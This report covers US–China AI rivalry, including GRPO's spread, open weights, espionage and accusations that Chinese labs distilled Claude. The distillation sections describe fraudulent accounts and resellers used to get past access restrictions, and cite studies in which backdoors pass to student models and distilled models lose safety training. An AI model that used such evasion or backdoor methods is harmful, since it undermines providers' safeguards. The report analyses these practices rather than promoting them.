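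Beijing's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in the newspaper China Daily compared the American proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Chinese officials share some of Amodei's concerns. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body warned in an updated safety framework that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported both).

 

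Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

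Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but gave no terms and may have been describing the same understanding. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment, which was narrower than the 2026 understanding but firmer.

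Neither government has announced any limit on how fast developers may train or release models. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries objected. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society had asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington sought it while cutting off China's computing power.

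### Does slowing down hand over the lead?

If the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind and Chinese labs won't slow down, an American pause longer than that gives up the lead. The summer's events offer limited evidence that Chinese labs won't slow down. But a two-week pause would use up only 6% to 12% of such a lead, even if it stopped all American progress.

Most safety rules would slow developers far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the tests required by current American proposals might cost a large developer $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a future model. According to people at AI labs, delays and extra staff would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and the post allows another 1% for the next round of rules. By its figures, the United States has ten times as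 much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. A 2% cost would reduce that ratio to 9.8 and shorten the lead by about three to six days. The post also allows for being wrong by a factor of ten; a 10% cost would shorten the lead by roughly two and a half to five weeks. This argument answers people who oppose safety tests, but it doesn't help Amodei's case, because he wants developers to hold back capabilities on purpose.

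A better defence of pausing is that followers depend on leaders. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who accelerates often pulls competitors along, because its discoveries leak. If so, a leader who pauses gives them less to learn from. Chinese labs would close the gap and then slow down near the frontier, where they would have to make their own discoveries with much less compute. The United States might lose its lead without China gaining a large one. This argument fails if Chinese labs can advance the frontier by themselves. They have had few chances to show whether they can while American labs have stayed ahead.

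Whether a lead is worth keeping depends partly on whether keeping it makes the rival speed up. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the case for racing into four claims: that AI could give a superpower the means to dominate the world, that American domination would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying remains its best option even after rivals react. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted. Mateusz doubts the assumption, which many of them share, that China would race whatever the United States did. In early 2025 the Chinese government showed little sign of seeking AI that could dominate the world, and an American crash programme could prompt it to start its own. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and that both could lose control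 of the AI they build.

The events of summer 2026 showed that Chinese companies won't follow a short, partial pause proposed by American competitors who also want to restrict China's access to chips. That doesn't settle this dispute, because nobody has yet offered Chinese companies a pause on equal terms, with a way to check that the Americans had stopped.

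## What do rivals learn from papers, open weights and people who move?

AI developers learn a great deal from foreign competitors without using anything those competitors keep private. They read papers, download open weights and hire people who have worked abroad. Papers have probably done the most to help developers catch up, and Chinese and Western developers have learned methods from each other's papers. Open weights now flow mainly from China to other countries, while the best-documented movement of researchers has been from China to the United States.

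### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its researchers first described the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), almost a year before R1 came out. GRPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. Without some estimate of this kind, a high reward could reflect either a good answer or an easy question. But the second model uses a lot of memory and computing power, so DeepSeek dropped it and compared several answers to the same question instead.

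The method has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. For R1, each group had 16.
2. A program scores every answer. In maths it checks the final result against the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary).
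4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It caps the benefit from any one large change, and penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

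| Right answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A right answer counts three times as much when the other three attempts failed as when only one of them did. If all four attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

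DeepSeek first used GRPO on a small maths model, whose score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a much larger gain. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. It produced about five million answers during training.

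### Who adopted the method abroad

Mistral, the French developer, used GRPO for its first reasoning model in June 2025. *Magistral* (2025) credits DeepSeek with "crucial insights" into how to train such models at scale. Mistral didn't train on another reasoning model's answers, and its model's AIME score still rose by nearly 50 percentage points. The company also changed GRPO. It removed the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, because the model drifted anyway and the copy used up compute, and it threw out groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong. It took another change, which lets rare but useful steps become more likely, from DAPO, a version of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published that March.

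The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built the reinforcement learning for *Olmo 3* (2025) on GRPO, adding parts of DAPO and of Dr GRPO, a correction by researchers in Singapore. By then the method had spread from California to Hangzhou, then to Paris and Seattle, with contributions from Beijing and Singapore. Nobody had needed permission or paid to use it. Researchers were still using GRPO as the standard baseline in October 2026, when *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) proposed a variant that scored six points higher than GRPO across five maths tests.

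GRPO spread both because DeepSeek had published it and because R1 worked. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year.

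These adopters are open developers and academics, who say what they use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their training to show whether they took up GRPO. OpenAI already had large-scale reinforcement learning working before R1, so it probably had less to gain than Mistral did. GRPO's adoption is strong evidence that Chinese papers help developers outside China, but weak evidence that they speed up the leading American companies.

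### What o1 revealed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced o1, disclosed that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. o1 averaged 74% on AIME, compared with 12% for the company's previous model, GPT-4o. A competitor who read the post knew which approach to try and how much that approach might improve results.

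Three Chinese labs showed reasoning models within 11 weeks of OpenAI's preview of o1. Moonshot announced K0-math in mid-November 2024, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 a few days later, and Alibaba followed with QwQ. K0-math reached 83% of the score of o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, on the AIME math competition, according to company tests reported in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*.

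Outsiders could learn from OpenAI's o1 announcement that reinforcement learning worked, but they had to find out for themselves which kind. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a roadmap for reproducing o1 based on what OpenAI had disclosed. A central part of the roadmap was search, in which a system explores many possible solutions and then learns from the best. DeepSeek also tried a form of search, but reported in January 2025 that it couldn't make it work at scale, and R1 did without it.

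DeepSeek's papers also help to show whether its work on reasoning began before o1, which the release dates left open. *DeepSeekMath* came out seven months before o1, so DeepSeek can't have got the algorithm from OpenAI's announcement. Afterwards, DeepSeek increased the scale. In early 2024, it limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). For R1-Zero, the limit was 32,768 tokens until late in training, when the researchers doubled it and the model's performance jumped.

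A lab that had studied OpenAI's charts might well have made that change. But DeepSeek also had a far larger base model by then, which could have made long reasoning worthwhile without any hint from OpenAI. Most likely, DeepSeek saw o1 as a reason to put more resources into a method it already had. That would still be a spillover from o1, but a smaller one than if DeepSeek had started from nothing.

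### What a downloader gets

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, modify it and see its architecture, meaning how many layers the network has and how they connect. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek spent about $6 million training the base model behind R1 and another $294,000 turning it into R1. A developer who started from the downloaded base model could therefore avoid about 95% of these training costs, although the figures leave out salaries, research and failed experiments.

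DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, and most developers also withhold much of their training code. Chan notes that many Chinese firms publish detailed technical reports with their weights, which fills part of the gap, but rivals can't gain experience from a report. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies made this point about DeepSeek in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, saying that many of its techniques weren't new and that the remarkable part was combining them successfully. A company that can run DeepSeek's model may still be unable to combine techniques in this way.

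At first, model weights and designs moved from the United States to China. In 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's Llama for its Yi models, though it trained the weights itself. The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had adapted it from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

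Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it in China. ChatBIT shows that open weights can reach a rival's military, but the military may have gained little, because the model was small and already dated, and Alibaba had released a Chinese model of similar size in 2023. Days after the report, Meta began to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

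Since 2025 the more prominent examples have been of American companies using Chinese models. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers were also building more new models on Chinese bases. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released Composer 2, and users soon found signs that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this and said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model.

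That quarter is far less than the 95% that a user of DeepSeek's base could have skipped. Cursor spent heavily on its own reinforcement learning, as more developers now do. The more a company spends on post-training, the smaller the share of the work a free base saves.

Some developers copy another model's design without using its weights. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3. Both divide much of the network into "experts" and use only a few for each token. Mistral halved the number of experts and made each one larger, then trained the model from scratch on its own chips. Using DeepSeek's design saved Mistral some expensive trial and error, but it still had to pay the full cost of training.

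A single product can also combine American and Chinese work. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3 weights and trained them further, partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1 and partly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced.

Open weights do little for a company that is already ahead, because the best open models have been several months behind the best closed ones. They help companies that build products on other companies' models and AI developers that are further behind, so Chinese weights matter a great deal to Cursor and much less to OpenAI.

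### The control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed the first American export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. The control covered only "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to the official summary by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that this meant closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth as many.

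The control applied to a model's weights but not its outputs, so a company could still have sold access to the model over the internet. It also covered some weights produced abroad. BIS told American cloud firms to be wary of training a powerful model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, because the subsidiary might then send the weights to its parent's country.

The control didn't cover open weights, partly because American export rules generally exclude published information and licensing can't restrict access to a file that anyone can already download. Officials also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. They exempted closed models weaker than the best open one as well, since a rival could download a better model for free.

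Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, Mondaq reported. BIS took another 18 months to issue a formal repeal. It sent a rule to the White House budget office in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-November it issued the rule on remote access to chips, which also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule takes legal effect only when it is published in the Federal Register, which was still pending on 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

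The control would have done little to prevent the transfers described so far, because they involved papers and open weights. It would probably have mainly affected American companies that wanted to keep their best models in foreign data centres.

### Where the researchers come from

DeepSeek's staff trained mostly in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers, and found affiliations for 201 of them. More than half (111) had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter (49) had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. The sample covers one unusual company, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to show that Chinese teams can produce "hardcore innovation", according to ChinaTalk. Other Chinese labs may depend more on people who trained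 abroad.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is one of those people. He took his first degree at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and interned at Google and Meta (Tech Buzz China, *YANG Zhilin*, 2026). While in the United States, he was first author of two influential papers, one of which let transformers take more text into account. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* notes that Moonshot's early plans also borrowed from OpenAI's example.

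Anyone in China could have read both papers, so it's hard to say how much of this know-how had to be brought by a person. Yang probably learned more from watching how American labs choose their experiments, which nobody publishes.

The flow of researchers to the United States is better documented. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 top Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Seven of the first 11 recruits to Meta's superintelligence lab, named in 2025, were born in China, according to the New York Times.

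Senior people have also gone the other way. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. The totals could understate the effect of a few such hires, since one person who knows which experiments failed can save a lab months. But there is no public data on how much knowledge any of them brought.

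The Chinese government has begun trying to keep its AI researchers and companies at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and other outlets reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities reportedly stopped two of its founders from leaving the country in March 2026, and the state planning agency blocked the sale in April.

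These restrictions may reduce what American companies learn by hiring from China. They could also discourage Chinese researchers in America from going home, if they fear they won't be able to leave again.

### What thieves have taken

In the clearest case of theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's data-centre technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text from internal documents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer. Ding was meanwhile setting up his own company in China, and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology.

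In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but it doesn't require that anyone benefited. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether any Chinese developer built anything with the files.

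No foreign government or company is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. In the known leaks, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an early Mistral model in 2024. The New York Times reported that an intruder also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read staff discussions about its technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

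This record is only partly reassuring, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. A large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. A stolen model would close the whole gap in one step, including any lead a company had kept in-house. But it would start to become outdated immediately, and the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

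### Which channel carries most?

Public evidence suggests that papers transfer more capability between developers than any other route. Mistral and the Allen Institute have both acknowledged using methods from China, and DeepSeek based its own method on one from OpenAI. It's much harder to trace an improvement in a model to a particular hire or theft.

Leading American companies now publish less about their methods, so Chinese labs often learn from them only that something works, as with o1. DeepSeek published its algorithm, settings and results in enough detail for developers in other countries to follow. Leading American companies have still set the direction more often, but since 2025 Chinese labs have published more about how to do the work.

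But papers and open weights can't fully explain why Chinese labs trail by only a few months. Mistral can read the same papers and download the same weights as Zhipu and Moonshot, but hasn't kept up with them. Chinese labs must have some other advantage, such as more engineers, fiercer competition at home or, if American companies' accusations are right, far more training on closed models' answers.

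## What can a rival learn from a model's answers?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer considerable ability, especially the ability to work through a problem in steps. There is little evidence that a follower can overtake a leader by distillation alone. American companies and agencies say that most of China's leading developers have secretly distilled American models on a huge scale. The accusers hold nearly all the evidence, and the companies among them compete with the firms they accuse.

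### How one model learns from another

Developers first used distillation to shrink models. A large model, the teacher, supplies examples, and a smaller and cheaper one, the student, learns to imitate it. *KDFP* (2026), which proposes a new variant, traces the idea to 2006 and its modern form to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015. When the teacher belongs to another company, the work has four steps:

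1. Developers collect prompts that exercise the skills they want, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and record its answers.
3. They filter the answers. A program can throw out wrong results in maths and code, and a model can grade the rest.
4. They train the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In a small academic example, *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained student models on 4,000 recorded answers. The researchers kept the students' original weights fixed and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

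At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities usually train the student to match them, by reducing a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Developers who have only the teacher's text use a simpler loss:

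loss = −ln q(w)

where w is the token the teacher actually wrote. In both cases they average the loss over every position in every answer.

Suppose a sentence begins "The bridge closed because of the". The teacher gives "storm" a probability of 0.6, "flood" 0.3 and "strike" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first loss is 0.28, and reducing it raises the student's probability for "storm", lowers it for "strike" and leaves "flood" about the same. If the teacher writes "storm", the second loss is 1.20, and the only signal to the student is that "storm" should be likelier. Over many samples of the teacher's writing, the second loss averages out to the first plus a constant, so both push the student towards the same probabilities, but training on text alone takes many more examples.

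A rival copying a closed model has to train on its text rather than match its full output probabilities, because the service sends customers text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that matching probabilities also requires the teacher and student models to share a vocabulary. Different developers' models usually divide text into tokens differently.

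### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

The final answer to a maths problem might be a single number. A student model trained only on that answer learns the conclusion but not how to reach it. If the teacher model writes out its reasoning, the student has hundreds or thousands of tokens to learn from, and each step may be small enough for a weaker model to follow.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference by testing a small Llama model (three billion weights) on school word problems from the GSM8K set and competition problems from the MATH set.

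| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the teachers' reasoning made a very large difference on the school problems, but on the harder ones it added only one to five percentage points over training on final answers alone. Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model scores about 78% on GSM8K, so the student probably already had much of the ability, and training on the reasoning helped it use that ability.

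These results help explain why American companies hide their models' raw reasoning. Claude now gives users a summary instead. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries taught the student model less than full reasoning did, though they still helped.

A rival can also learn from a stronger model without imitating it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A strong model can judge essays and plans, which are hard to grade with a simple program.

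### The accusations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

On 23 February Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax while the lab was still training the model it was collecting the exchanges for. It also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence of spillover, because a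 follower changed its own training within a day of the leader's release.

The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to CyberScoop, the advisory described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and listed the American models that each had targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the agencies said DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data. The agencies also judged that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much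 weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The last column of this table is an estimate that assumes an average of 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing per exchange.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
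| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 300 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 24 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 billion |

The five counts total about 190 million. Anthropic said Alibaba had used the exchanges to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

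In a June letter to two senators, reported by Euronext (2026), Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap by 36 days, so the figures can't be added together. They are compatible if Alibaba sped up after 5 June. Its average from 6 June to the end of July would then have been between 2.2 and 2.7 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it sent the letter. It hasn't published enough to show which happened.

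### How much text is that?

The assumption of 2,000 tokens is rough. A short chat reply might have 500 and a long piece of coding 10,000, so Alibaba's total could be anywhere from 75 billion to 1.5 trillion. As a loose check, the agencies' advisory put the number of tokens Zhipu obtained from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus in the billions, which fits the estimate of 7 billion from Claude.

Three hundred billion tokens is about 2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, but far more than post-training seems to need. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's alleged exchanges number almost 190 times as many. Anthropic says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the labs collected were enough for a significant improvement. The number of exchanges is therefore a better measure of the labs' effort than of their gains.

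Some of the exchanges were not used as training examples. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, and Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work.

The text would also have been cheap. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million, although long prompts could add a lot to that. Training a model the size of V3 on all of them once would take about 2% of the compute used for V3's pre-training. These figures suggest that the imitation itself depends less on advanced chips than the reinforcement learning that often follows, although Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still depends on them.

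### Resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The labs it accuses mostly reached the model through resellers, which hold large numbers of accounts and sell access to anyone. Ordinary customers use the same resellers, so a lab's traffic is hard to tell apart from theirs.

Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts. A developer that buys them gets training data without querying the models itself. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, bought such transcripts. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

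A reseller has no stake in which country leads. It earns money by selling access to a model and sometimes by selling users' conversations too, and those users may never find out. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba, which suggests that several competing labs had bought from the same supplier. A company that blocks one lab may therefore disrupt other labs and innocent customers as well.

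### What the accused say

China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to its architecture. That could well be true, but it wouldn't rule out distillation, since a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on another model's answers.

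In response to a narrower charge, DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on AI-written text already on the web.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. In its February post, Anthropic also called it widely used and legitimate, and said leading labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Beijing has made the same accusation against American companies. American companies do train on Chinese models' answers, as Nvidia did with R1's, but DeepSeek publishes R1 under a licence that allows it.

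The legal position is less clear. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. Opening accounts with stolen cards, which Anthropic also alleges, is a crime whatever the purpose. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June. Bessent has threatened sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", but hasn't defined that line.

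Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in February, some corroboration from other companies. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic loses business to cheap Chinese models and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it gains if people believe that Chinese progress depends on Claude. Its counts may still be right, and inventing them would risk its reputation with the officials it wants to persuade. The advisory carries more authority, but it isn't clear how much of it relies on the companies' own data.

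Reuters found evidence of distillation independently of the accusers. In November, its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and concluded that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry (published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

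The review shows that Chinese developers distil American models and often say so in print. It doesn't confirm the covert campaigns, because a project with 10,750 examples is weak evidence about one with 151 million exchanges. One of Reuters' sources gave a more suggestive detail, saying that Chinese developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies would have less reason to ask this if they weren't doing any organised collection.

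### What carries over, and what gets lost

The most useful comparison is probably the one in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek tried two ways of teaching a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to reason. One version, trained with a long run of reinforcement learning, scored 47% on the AIME maths contest. Another, trained without reinforcement learning to imitate R1's written answers, scored 72.6%. R1 itself, with about 20 times as many weights, scored 79.8%. At the smaller size, imitating a strong model worked much better than reinforcement learning and used less compute.

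How well a student model learns depends partly on how the teacher model writes, because text to which the student assigns very low probability is harder to learn from. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* found it useful, when training a small model to operate websites, to have a leading model rewrite demonstrations to stay close to the small model's own situations and style. Bulk transcripts from someone else's customers would not be tailored to the student in this way.

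Test scores can carry over too, even without the skill they are meant to measure. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every student then scored higher on GPQA, including students trained only on sequences of numbers that the teachers had written. Such transfer could make public tests less reliable, but it may not occur in Chinese models trained on Claude. The experiments used Qwen and Gemma models, and in earlier work on number sequences by Cloud and colleagues, hidden traits passed between models only when both had the same base.

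The same study gave some teachers a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse to answer. Students picked up the backdoor only weakly from text, but much more strongly when they could match the teachers' full probabilities. Students trained on text seem to learn mainly what the recorded answers show, so they can easily miss a behaviour that rarely appears in them.

Safety training is easily lost for the same reason. A developer collecting maths and code will record few refusals. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites two studies in which distilled models often lost their teacher's safety training. Anthropic says its own research found the same, and that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. Such gains would be expected if the student learns general reasoning, but independent researchers would need to repeat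 the work to confirm this. Chinese developers can also add their own safety training.

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published research fits the second view better. R1-Zero and Mistral's Magistral both learned to reason well through reinforcement learning, without copying a teacher model's reasoning. Distillation could matter more in long coding tasks, where Anthropic says the labs concentrated their efforts, and where public recipes are harder to find. It might also help explain why Mistral, which hasn't faced these accusations, trails the Chinese labs, though Mistral differs from them in many other ways.

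### Can a follower overtake by distilling?

"The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Bessent said in September. That is nearly true of a developer that only distills. It can't collect a model's answers until it has access to the model, and then it has to train and test its own. The Shanghai researchers took about two months to go from o1's preview to a paper. Meanwhile, the leader is working on its next model and may have a stronger one in-house that outsiders can't query.

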